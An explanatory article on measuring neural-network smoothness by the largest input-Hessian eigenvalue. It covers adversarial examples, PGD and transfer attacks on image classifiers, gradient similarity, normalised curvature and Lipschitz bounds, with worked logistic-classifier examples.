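# Model smoothness measured by the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian

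## What are input gradients, adversarial examples and transfer?

In research on the security of neural networks, model smoothness is a measure of how steady the gradient of a classifier's loss stays when the input changes a little. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) take the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input (the Hessian), find its dominant eigenvalue at each input, and average it over the data. A smaller average means a smoother model. Smoothness may be related to two problems. Tiny, well-chosen changes to an input can make a classifier give a wrong answer, and a change that fools one classifier often fools another.

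### The loss as a function of the input

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network does this by computing a raw score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* gives an example in which a classifier assigns a picture the logits 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, so the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

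Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. The loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$ if the picture shows a chicken and $-\log 0.10 \approx 2.30$ if it shows a dog.

This loss depends on the network's weights $\theta$, the input $x$ and the label $y$. Training holds the data fixed, differentiates the loss with respect to the weights, and moves them in the direction that lowers the loss. Studying smoothness involves holding the weights and label fixed and differentiating with respect to the input pixels. The loss as a function of the input alone is called the input loss, $L(x)$, and its vector of first derivatives is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$.

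The simplest classifier, whose logits are a linear function of the pixels, $W^\top x + b$, shows how closely the two derivatives are related. Write $p$ for the vector of predicted probabilities and $\mathbf{y}$ for the vector with a 1 at the true label and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is $p - \mathbf{y}$, which for the chicken picture is $(0.21, -0.31, 0.10)$. Multiplying this vector by the pixels gives the derivative with respect to the weights, $x(p-\mathbf{y})^\top$, and multiplying it by the weights gives the input gradient, $W(p-\mathbf{y})$. For a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels and ten labels, $W$ and the derivative with respect to it each have 7,840 entries. The input gradient has only 784, one per pixel, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.

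Second derivatives can also be taken with respect to either the weights or the input. Much of the work on "sharp" and "flat" solutions in deep learning concerns the Hessian with respect to the weights, which is a different matrix from the input Hessian, even for the same network and picture.

### Slope and bend

If an image has only two pixels, every possible image is a point on a plane, and the input loss can be pictured as the height of the ground above that point. The input gradient points straight uphill, and its length is the steepness of the slope. The ground may also bend, so that its slope changes from place to place. A tilted board has the same slope everywhere because it doesn't bend, while a bowl is level at its lowest point but curves upward around it.

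In symbols, for an input with $d$ coordinates,

$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_d}\right), \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j}.$$

The entry $H_{ij}$ of the input Hessian gives the rate at which the slope along coordinate $i$ changes as one moves along coordinate $j$. For a small step $\delta$,

$$\nabla_x L(x+\delta) \approx \nabla_x L(x) + H\delta, \qquad L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

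When the second derivatives are continuous, the order of differentiation does not matter, so $H$ is symmetric. The lecture notes *Multivariable Calculus* explain that symmetry guarantees real eigenvalues and a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. An eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is a direction $v$ for which $Hv = \lambda v$. A step along $v$ changes the gradient by $\lambda$ times the step.

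The surface $L = 3x_1 + 2x_1^2 - 3x_2^2$ has gradient $(3, 0)$ at the origin. Its Hessian is diagonal, with entries 4 and $-6$, which are also its eigenvalues. A step of 0.1 from the origin along the first axis changes the gradient to $(3.4, 0)$, and the same step along the second axis changes it to $(3, -0.6)$. A positive eigenvalue means the surface curves upwards along that axis, and a negative one means it curves downwards. The dominant eigenvalue is the one with the largest absolute value, here $-6$, even though 4 is larger.

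A real input Hessian is much bigger. For the 28-by-28 picture, it has 784 rows and 784 columns, or 614,656 entries, so it is useful to summarize it with a single number. Even the linear classifier has a curved loss, because the softmax is nonlinear although the logits are linear in the input. The input Hessian of this loss is $W\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)W^\top$, where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal.

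### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. A person usually wouldn't notice the change. In an example from the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a network correctly labels a picture of a panda, but labels it a wombat after someone adds faint noise.

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would make a classifier give an image a chosen wrong label, and compared such changes with random noise on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06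 reduced accuracy to zero. The changes therefore lie in rare directions that a random search would be unlikely to find. Szegedy and colleagues described this as a failure of smoothness, meaning that nearby inputs should get the same label. That is a looser idea than a steady gradient, and a classifier can have one without the other. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that linear classifiers have the same weakness. Their logits have a constant gradient, but a small change to the input can still change the label if that gradient is large enough.

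To compare attacks, researchers fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest size that the change $\delta$ may have. Size needs a norm, and two are common:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L2 norm of a perturbation is its ordinary length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 lets all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit change by 0.1 at once, which gives an L2 distance of up to $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. A value of $\varepsilon$ therefore means very little without its norm. Zhang and colleagues use L2 in their theorem and when training their networks, and L-infinity in their main attack experiments, with budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 (4, 8 or 16 levels on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale).

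Attackers find adversarial examples by climbing the input loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat as the one-step case, moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x)\right).$$

If the loss were linear in the input everywhere within the budget, this single step would reach the highest loss available to an L-infinity attacker. If the loss curves, the gradient at the starting point soon becomes inaccurate as the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of the same kind and recomputes the input gradient after each one. Whenever a step leaves the budget, PGD projects the input back into it.

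Adversarial training uses such attacks as a defence. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left( \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right).$$

The inner part is a search for the worst change within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that even that change does little harm. In practice, this means running PGD on each training example and training on the result. Their best MNIST network kept an accuracy above 89% against the strongest attacks they tried. The figure was 46% for their network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy under such attacks is the usual measure of adversarial robustness.

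### Transfer from one model to another

PGD needs the input gradient of the model under attack, which an attacker often cannot access. The attacker can instead make the adversarial example on a model they do have, the surrogate, and then try it on the model they want to fool, the target. The example transfers if it fools the target too. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. Mądry and colleagues report that their two networks kept accuracies of more than 95% and 64% against transfer attacks, compared with the 89% and 46% given above for direct attacks.

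Szegedy and colleagues were already measuring transfer in 2013, and they found that it can be stronger in one direction than the other. Examples made on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units led to an error rate of 20.3% on a similar network with layers of 100 units, while examples made on the smaller network led to an error rate of only 6.6% on the larger one. Raw error rates can also overstate transfer. One heavily regularised linear classifier misclassified 22.7% of the examples made on another linear classifier, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training digits.

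Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, use a stricter definition, under which an input is transferable only if the surrogate and the target both classify the original correctly and both misclassify the altered version. Zhang and colleagues use the same rule for untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts. In a targeted attack, both models must give the wrong label the attacker chose. The theorems in the two papers concern the probability, over the data, that an input is transferable. Experiments usually report a transfer rate, the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the target.

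Transfer rates vary a lot with the surrogate, target, attack and budget, so comparing them across papers is risky. With an ordinary surrogate on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 4/255, Zhang and colleagues measured untargeted rates between 42.3% and 70.7% across four target networks. At 16/255, the rates against the same targets were between 90.6% and 98.6%, which leaves little room for any surrogate to do better. Targeted attacks at 4/255 succeeded only 12.7% to 34.9% of the time. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, complain that the field still lacks a standard framework for evaluating transfer attacks.

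### Gradient similarity and gradient invariance

If two models have input gradients that point the same way at an image, then a step that raises the loss of one will, at least at first, raise the loss of the other. Gradient similarity measures this agreement as the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. For a surrogate $F$ and a target $G$ it is

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\nabla_x L_F(x,y) \cdot \nabla_x L_G(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x L_F(x,y)\|_2 \; \|\nabla_x L_G(x,y)\|_2}.$$

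The value is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the gradients' lengths.

Model smoothness is meant to capture gradient invariance, which is how alike one model's gradients are at two nearby inputs. Gradient invariance is easy to confuse with gradient similarity, which compares the gradients of two models at the same input.

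Invariance and similarity can each be present without the other. Suppose one model's loss depends only on the first pixel and another's only on the second, and each rises at a constant rate. Each gradient is the same at every input, so invariance is perfect, but the two gradients are perpendicular. Two exact copies of a model with a very rough loss surface have a similarity of 1 at every input, even though their gradient changes direction sharply between neighbouring images.

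In the slides for their conference talk, Zhang and colleagues point out that similarity depends on both the surrogate and the target, so an attacker who cannot inspect the target cannot measure it. The attacker can measure and train for smoothness, which depends only on the surrogate.

### Where the measure came from

Researchers suspected that rough loss surfaces hinder transfer before they used this measure of smoothness. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025), Wu and colleagues found in experiments in 2018 that local non-smoothness of the loss surface made adversarial examples transfer less well, and Yang and colleagues established the first theoretical link between transfer, smoothness and gradient similarity three years later.

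That paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Yang and colleagues proved lower and upper bounds on the probability of transfer, and smoothness enters the bounds through a global constant $\beta$. This is a Lipschitz constant of the input gradient, meaning that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance between any two inputs. They wanted an ensemble (a group of models with combined predictions) whose members would not all be fooled by the same adversarial example, and they argued that perpendicular gradients are not enough unless the models are also smooth.

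Zhang and colleagues (preprint July 2023; IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2024) used the framework to study which surrogate gives an attacker the examples that transfer best. To measure smoothness on real networks and data, they replaced the global constant with the dominant eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over the data distribution. Their theorem still requires a worst case, so there they use the eigenvalue's largest value over the data.

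## How does the largest Hessian eigenvalue measure the stability of a gradient?

The absolute value of the input Hessian's dominant eigenvalue is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes in any direction from one input. Zhang and colleagues use it to compute a single number for a whole model.

### The definition

Let $F$ be a model and $D$ a data distribution that produces pairs of an input $x$ and its true label $y$. For each pair, take the input Hessian and find its dominant eigenvalue, which Zhang and colleagues write as $\sigma(\cdot)$. Their Definition 1 has two parts. The average smoothness $\sigma_F$ is the expectation of this eigenvalue over $D$, and the upper smoothness $\bar\sigma_F$ is its supremum, the smallest number that no value exceeds:

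$$\sigma_F = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sigma\!\left(\nabla_x^2 L_F(x,y)\right)\right], \qquad \bar\sigma_F = \sup_{(x,y)\sim D} \sigma\!\left(\nabla_x^2 L_F(x,y)\right).$$

Average smoothness and upper smoothness both measure how sharply the loss surface bends, so a smaller value means a smoother model. The two can differ widely. If the largest eigenvalue is 1 at 99 of 100 images and 101 at the other, the average smoothness is 2 and the upper smoothness is 101.

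Nobody knows the true data distribution, so Zhang and colleagues estimate $\sigma_F$ as the mean over a sample of the training data. They also note that $\bar\sigma_F$ never exceeds the global constant $\beta$.

### From the eigenvalue to the change in the gradient

Suppose the input moves in a straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$. Each short piece of the journey changes the gradient by the Hessian at that point times the piece. Adding up the pieces gives the total change:

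$$\nabla_x L(x+\delta) - \nabla_x L(x) = \int_0^1 H(x+t\delta)\,\delta \; dt.$$

This holds when the second derivatives are continuous along the line. To bound the change, we need to know how much a Hessian can lengthen a vector. Any step is a combination of the Hessian's perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$, scaled to length 1: $\delta = \sum_i c_i v_i$. The Hessian multiplies each component by its eigenvalue. Writing $\lambda_*$ for the largest absolute eigenvalue,

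$$\|H\delta\|_2^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i^2 c_i^2 \;\le\; \lambda_*^2 \sum_i c_i^2 = \lambda_*^2 \|\delta\|_2^2.$$

Applying this at every point on the line gives

$$\|\nabla_x L(x+\delta) - \nabla_x L(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \max_{0\le t\le 1} \lambda_*(x+t\delta).$$

So the gradient changes by at most the length of the step times the largest absolute Hessian eigenvalue anywhere along the step. The surface $L = 3x_1 + 2x_1^2 - 3x_2^2$ from the previous section has eigenvalues 4 and $-6$ everywhere, so a step of length 0.1 can change its gradient by at most 0.6. A step along the second axis changes it by exactly that amount.

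If the step $\delta$ is so short that the Hessian barely changes, the eigenvalue at $x$ is enough to bound the change in the gradient. Averaged over the data, this change is at most $\sigma_F\|\delta\|_2$, so a small $\sigma_F$ means that the gradient is nearly invariant to short steps. The bound may not hold for a longer step, because $\sigma_F$ uses the Hessian only at the data points and the eigenvalue may be larger between $x$ and $x+\delta$.

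The bound also grows with the length of the step, so Zhang and colleagues expect smoothness to matter less for very small perturbation budgets, where the gradient can change only a little whatever the eigenvalue is.

The dominant eigenvalue describes how fast the gradient changes in the worst direction, and in most directions the gradient of a real network changes much more slowly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, computed all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian of a ResNet-18 (a standard image classifier with 18 layers) at 100 random test images. They did this for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and found that only a few eigenvalues were large. If only one eigenvalue were nonzero, a step in a random direction would typically change the gradient by about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or one fifty-fifth,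 of the maximum.

Attackers follow the gradient rather than a random direction, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the gradient partly aligns with the direction of greatest curvature. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the cosine between the gradient and the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue averaged 0.43 in absolute value, compared with about 0.02 for two random vectors in a space of this size. A bound for the worst direction is therefore much more relevant to an attack than to random noise.

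The largest eigenvalue doesn't measure how many directions are curved. A Hessian with one eigenvalue of 6 and 3,071 zeros gets the same score as one with 3,072 eigenvalues of 6, although a random step would change the gradient far more in the second case.

### How far the gradient can turn

A gradient can change in length or in direction. Only a change in direction can alter a fast-gradient-sign attack, because the sign of each gradient component sets the direction in which the attack moves that pixel.

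Let $g$ be the gradient at $x$ and $\Delta$ its change, so that the new gradient is $g+\Delta$. If we draw $g$ as an arrow from the origin, the tip of the new arrow lies within a distance $\|\Delta\|_2$ of the old tip, that is, inside a ball of that radius. As long as $\|\Delta\|_2 < \|g\|_2$, the ball doesn't reach the origin. The new arrow turns furthest when it just grazes the ball. It then meets the ball's radius at a right angle, which makes a right-angled triangle with $\|g\|_2$ as its longest side and $\|\Delta\|_2$ opposite the angle of the turn, $\theta$. Hence

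$$\sin\theta \;\le\; \frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{\|g\|_2} \;\le\; \frac{\|\delta\|_2 \, \max_t \lambda_*(x+t\delta)}{\|g\|_2}.$$

Once $\|\Delta\|_2$ is larger than $\|g\|_2$, the new gradient could point anywhere and the bound says nothing.

On the surface above, a step of 0.1 from the origin along the second axis turns the gradient by 11.3 degrees, and the bound allows up to 11.5. A step along the first axis lengthens the gradient without turning it.

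How far the gradient turns therefore also depends on its length and on the angle between the change and the gradient. A given change turns a short gradient further than a long one, and only the part of the change perpendicular to the gradient turns it. Measurements by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that this angle can vary a lot between models. After they trained their network further on adversarial examples, the average cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction rose from 0.43 to 0.90. For a short step along that direction, the perpendicular part of the change is about 90% of the total at a cosine of 0.43, but only 44% at a cosine of 0.90. The gradient would therefore have turned less even if the eigenvalue and the gradient's length had stayed the same.

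### Does the sign of the eigenvalue matter?

Definition 1 doesn't specify whether the dominant eigenvalue keeps its sign. The proof of Zhang and colleagues' transfer theorem requires the absolute value, because it uses the inequality $|\xi^\top H \xi| \le \bar\sigma_F \|\xi\|_2^2$ for a vector $\xi$ no longer than the budget, which would be false if $\bar\sigma_F$ were negative. They also explain in the notes to their code, on ecosyste.ms' *TransferAttackSurrogates* page, that they compute the eigenvalue of largest magnitude and report its absolute value.

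The largest signed eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, answers a different question: how fast can the loss rise? Along a step $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta) \;\le\; L(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 \, \max_{0\le t\le 1}\lambda_{\max}(x+t\delta).$$

A large negative eigenvalue makes the loss fall below its linear approximation in that direction, so it doesn't help an attacker raise the loss quickly. But it changes the gradient as fast as a positive eigenvalue of the same size. On a surface with Hessian eigenvalues $-1$ and $-50$, the loss never rises above the linear approximation, yet a step of 0.1 can change the gradient by 5.

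Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use both absolute and signed eigenvalues. They describe a classifier as locally linear when the absolute eigenvalues are small, but their theorem on the smallest change that fools a classifier uses the largest signed eigenvalue, which they assume isn't negative. Zhang and colleagues also link the largest eigenvalue to a rise in the loss in their analysis of adversarial training. They assume that the training input is a local minimum of the loss, where no eigenvalue is negative, so the largest signed and largest absolute eigenvalues are the same.

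The average uses absolute values because signed values can cancel. Suppose the dominant eigenvalue is 6 at one image and $-6$ at another. The signed average is 0, the same as for a perfectly flat gradient, although a step of 0.1 can change the gradient by 0.6 at either image. The absolute average is 6. With signed values, a smaller number would also no longer mean a smoother model, because $-100$ would rank below 0.

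How often negative eigenvalues occur depends on the model and on how one measures the curvature. Let $z_k$ be the logits, $G$ the matrix whose columns are their input gradients, and $p_k$ and $\mathbf{y}_k$ the entries of the probability vector $p$ and the label vector $\mathbf{y}$. By the chain rule, the input Hessian is

$$H = G\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)G^\top + \sum_k (p_k - \mathbf{y}_k)\,\nabla_x^2 z_k.$$

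*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar split. The part with $G$ comes from the softmax. It has the same form as the Hessian of the linear classifier and never has negative eigenvalues. The sum comes from the curvature of the logits, and its eigenvalues can have either sign.

Many networks use ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, so, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out, the Hessian of its logits is zero wherever it exists. The sum is then zero, and every eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian is zero or positive. Negative curvature can still appear when gradients are compared a finite distance apart. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) uses such comparisons to estimate the trace of the input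 Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. It reports a consistently negative trace at adversarial examples near local maxima of the loss, so at least one eigenvalue must be negative there. An attacker has already changed these inputs to increase the loss, so the finding doesn't show that negative eigenvalues dominate at ordinary images.

### A worked example: the logistic classifier

A logistic classifier is a linear classifier with two labels. Only the difference between the two logits matters, so a single weight vector $w$ is enough. Let $m = w\cdot x + b$ be the logit of the right class minus the logit of the wrong one, called the margin. The probability of the right class is $s = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the loss is $L = -\log s$. Differentiating twice gives

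$$\nabla_x L = -(1-s)\,w, \qquad H = s(1-s)\,ww^\top.$$

The matrix $ww^\top$ sends every vector to a multiple of $w$. The Hessian therefore has only one nonzero eigenvalue, $s(1-s)\|w\|_2^2$, and its eigenvector points along $w$.

Take a weight vector of length 4 and an input with a margin of 4.6. The input's distance to the decision boundary, where the two classes are equally likely, is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, $4.6/4 = 1.15$. The other quantities follow:

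| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right class | $s = 1/(1+e^{-4.6})$ | 0.990 |
| Length of the input gradient | $(1-s)\times 4$ | 0.040 |
| Dominant eigenvalue | $s(1-s)\times 16$ | 0.158 |

If the input moves 0.25 towards the boundary, the margin falls from 4.6 to 3.6 and the gradient grows from 0.040 to 0.106, a change of 0.067. Multiplying the step by the eigenvalue at the starting point gives $0.25 \times 0.158 = 0.039$, which is too small to bound this change. The eigenvalue rises to 0.414 along the way, so the correct bound is $0.25 \times 0.414 = 0.104$. The bound therefore needs the largest eigenvalue on the whole line, not just the one at $x$.

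The gradient's direction doesn't change at all, because the gradient at every input is a negative multiple of the same vector $w$. Only its length can change. The bound on the turn doesn't take this into account. For a step of 0.1 towards the boundary, the largest eigenvalue along the way is 0.233, and the bound allows a turn of up to 36 degrees. For the step of 0.25, the ratio in the bound is 2.6, so the bound allows any direction.

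Low curvature therefore keeps the gradient's direction stable, provided that the gradient isn't too short, but a stable direction doesn't require low curvature. The logistic classifier's loss is curved, yet one fast-gradient-sign step reaches the highest loss within any L-infinity budget, as it would for a linear loss, because the loss always rises as the margin falls and the margin is linear in the input. In *TRS*, Yang and colleagues use $\beta = 0$ for a model that is linear in its input. The logistic classifier isn't linear in this sense because its loss is curved, even though its logits are linear.

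### Dividing the curvature by the gradient's length

The dominant eigenvalue also depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the logistic loss by ten raises the eigenvalue at the example input from 0.158 to 1.58. The model would count as ten times less smooth, although its gradients would point in the same directions and an attacker would take the same steps.

Srinivas and colleagues object to using the size of the Hessian as a measure of curvature for this reason. Robust models tend to have short gradients, and a loss with short gradients tends to have a small Hessian too. A small Hessian alone can't show whether the model is closer to linear or just has a flatter loss. They propose normalised curvature instead:

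$$C(x) = \frac{\|H(x)\|_2}{\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2 + c}.$$

Here $\|H\|_2$ is the spectral norm, which for a symmetric matrix equals the largest absolute eigenvalue, and $c$ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies both the numerator and the gradient's length by ten, so the ratio stays almost the same. The same ratio, without $c$, appears in the bound on the turn, so for a short step $\sin\theta$ is at most about $\|\delta\|_2\,C(x)$.

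Srinivas and colleagues also bound the relative change in the gradient over longer steps. If $C$ is at most $C_{\max}$ at every input, then

$$\frac{\|\nabla_x L(x+\delta) - \nabla_x L(x)\|_2}{\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2} \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 C_{\max}\, e^{\|\delta\|_2 C_{\max}}.$$

The exponential appears because the gradient may grow between $x$ and $x+\delta$, and when the gradient is larger, the Hessian can be larger too at the same ratio of Hessian norm to gradient norm. If the loss is quadratic near $x$, the right-hand side simplifies to $\|\delta\|_2\,C(x)$.

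In the logistic example, ignoring $c$, the ratio is $0.158/0.040 = 3.96$. In general it is $s\|w\|_2$, so it is never more than 4. For the step of 0.25, $\|\delta\|_2 C_{\max}$ equals 1, and the bound allows the gradient to change by 2.7 times its original length, while the actual change is 1.7 times. Normalised curvature removes the effect of the loss's scale, but it doesn't distinguish a gradient that grows from one that turns, since it is 3.96 here although the gradient's direction is constant.

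On trained networks, the raw and normalised measures can rank models differently. Srinivas and colleagues measured both on test images from CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, for ResNet-18 networks trained in several ways. One method, gradient regularisation, penalises long input gradients during training. Another uses their own low-curvature networks, whose layers are designed to keep an upper bound on normalised curvature small. The values are averages over two training runs.

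| Training | Mean gradient length | Mean Hessian norm | Mean normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 69.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 8.9 | 777 | 89.5 |
| Low-curvature and gradient regularisation | 9.9 | 154 | 25.3 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 63.8 |

All five networks had accuracies between 77.0% and 77.4%, so the differences don't come from one being a much better classifier. The network with gradient regularisation is smoother than the low-curvature network by the Hessian norm, which is what average smoothness measures, but less smooth by normalised curvature. Adversarial training reduces the Hessian norm to a twelfth of the standard value but normalised curvature only to about a quarter, so much of the apparent gain in smoothness comes from shorter gradients. Dividing the other two columns doesn't give the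 last column, because the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of the averages. For the standard network, that division gives 308 instead of 271.

Srinivas and colleagues tested the link to gradient stability by adding random noise with an L2 length between 0.001 and 0.1 to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and measuring the relative change in the gradient. This change was about ten times smaller in the low-curvature networks than in the standard ones, and it grew with the noise roughly as the simplified bound predicts. The result is good evidence that normalised curvature tracks gradient stability under random changes to the input, but weaker evidence about attacks, because random noise mostly misses the few directions in which the gradient changes fastest.

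The eigenvalue guarantees something only for very short steps. At an image with the standard network's average ratio of 271, the bound on the turn holds only for steps shorter than $1/271$, or about 0.004. The smallest attack that Srinivas and colleagues tried on these networks had an L2 budget of 0.05, more than ten times as long. Even at the lowest average ratio in the table, 25.3, the limit is 0.04, which is still below that budget. At the size of a real attack, the eigenvalue at the original image therefore only indicates how rough the surface is likely to be, and experiments are needed to find out whether it predicts anything about attacks.

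The two measures also differ in how much they change between training and test images. In the standard network, the average gradient length and Hessian norm were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while normalised curvature differed by only 2.5%. Srinivas and colleagues leave the reason open. Confidence may be part of the reason, because in the logistic example the gradient and the eigenvalue both shrink towards zero as $s$ approaches 1, while their ratio settles near 4. The gap means that an average smoothness estimated on training images, as Zhang and colleagues propose, could be far lower than the same model's value on new images.

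## How does an average over data differ from a global Lipschitz constant?

Average smoothness describes how a model behaves at typical data points, while a global Lipschitz constant holds for every input the model could receive, including images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the global constant with an average, they gave up a guarantee that their theorem depends on.

### The Lipschitz constant of the gradient

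The constant $\beta$ limits how fast the input gradient can change. In Definition 5 of *TRS*, Yang and colleagues give the name $\beta$-smooth to a model whose gradients at any two inputs $u$ and $v$ satisfy

$$\|\nabla_x L(u,y) - \nabla_x L(v,y)\|_2 \;\le\; \beta\,\|u-v\|_2.$$

The condition has to hold for every label $y$, right or wrong. A model that satisfies it for one $\beta$ also satisfies it for any larger $\beta$, so the global smoothness constant is the smallest $\beta$ for which the condition holds.

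Robustness research more often uses the Lipschitz constant of a model's output, which bounds the first derivative and so limits how fast the scores change. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) defines both this constant and the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, which bounds the second derivative. The function $4x$ has an output constant of 4 and a gradient constant of 0 because its slope is 4 everywhere. A ReLU network has a finite output constant, but its gradient jumps at the kinks, so its gradient constant $\beta$ is infinite.

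The output's Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee. If one class beats another by a margin of 4.6, and the margin changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, then no input change shorter than $4.6/4 = 1.15$ can reverse their order. But the constant is hard to find. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers, is Lipschitz, but that nobody knows the constant after ordinary training. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, according to *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025). When the activation functions have slopes of at most 1, multiplying the spectral norms of the weight matrices gives an upper bound with little computation, but *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes this bound as typically loose.

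In the logistic example, with a weight vector of length 4, the loss and its gradient happen to have the same Lipschitz constant. The gradient's length, $(1-s)\times 4$, approaches 4 at badly misclassified inputs, so the loss's constant is 4. The gradient's constant, $\beta$, is $4^2/4 = 4$. With a weight vector of length 8, the constants would be 8 for the loss and 16 for the gradient.

### Why the average is at most β

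The three measures of smoothness always come in the same order:

$$\sigma_F \;\le\; \bar\sigma_F \;\le\; \beta.$$

A mean can't exceed the supremum of the same values, so $\sigma_F \le \bar\sigma_F$. Moving a short distance $t$ from any data point along the dominant eigenvector changes the gradient by about $t$ times the eigenvalue. The change per unit of distance approaches the eigenvalue's absolute value as $t$ shrinks, so $\beta$ must be at least as large as the absolute eigenvalue at every data point, which gives $\bar\sigma_F \le \beta$. If the second derivatives are continuous and the input space is convex, $\beta$ equals the supremum of the absolute eigenvalue over all inputs and labels.

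Going from $\bar\sigma_F$ to $\sigma_F$ discards the tail of the distribution, since a few very rough data points can have little effect on the average. Going from $\beta$ to $\bar\sigma_F$ discards every input outside the data and every wrong label. Labels matter because the part of the input Hessian that comes from the curvature of the logits depends on the label.

The dominant eigenvalue of the logistic loss is $16\,s(1-s)$. It peaks at 4 on the decision boundary, where $s = 1/2$, which is about 25 times the 0.158 at the data point. Suppose 99 of 100 data points have a margin of 4.6 and the last has a margin of 1, where the eigenvalue is 3.15. Then the average over the data, $\sigma_F$, is 0.19, the maximum over the data, $\bar\sigma_F$, is 3.15, and the global Lipschitz constant, $\beta$, is 4.

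This order holds within one model, but the two measures can rank a pair of models differently. Doubling the logistic classifier's weights and bias doesn't change any of its predicted labels. The margin at the data point rises from 4.6 to 9.2, and the eigenvalue there falls from 0.158 to 0.0065, but $\beta$ rises from 4 to 16. On data like this point, the doubled model is therefore about 24 times smoother by the average, but rougher than the original by $\beta$.

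### Is the upper smoothness a tighter bound?

Zhang and colleagues present $\bar\sigma_F \le \beta$ as an advantage because it makes their measure a "tighter bound" for the loss gradient. But the smaller value is a tighter bound only if it still limits the gradient. The loss at a perturbed input depends on the curvature along the whole path to that input, and most of the path lies outside the data over which $\bar\sigma_F$ is averaged.

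Suppose every data point in the logistic example has a margin of 4.6, so that $\sigma_F$ and $\bar\sigma_F$ are both 0.158. An attacker has to move the input by 1.15 to reach the decision boundary. The quadratic estimate of the loss there, using the data point's own curvature, is

$$0.010 + 1.15\times 0.040 + \tfrac12\times 0.158\times 1.15^2 \approx 0.160.$$

The true loss at the boundary is $-\log\tfrac12 \approx 0.693$, more than four times as high. The estimate is also too low for shorter steps:

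| Step towards the boundary | True loss | Estimate from the data point's eigenvalue | Bound from the largest eigenvalue within the step's length | Bound from β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| 0.50 | 0.072 | 0.050 | 0.159 | 0.530 |
| 1.15 | 0.693 | 0.160 | 2.701 | 2.701 |

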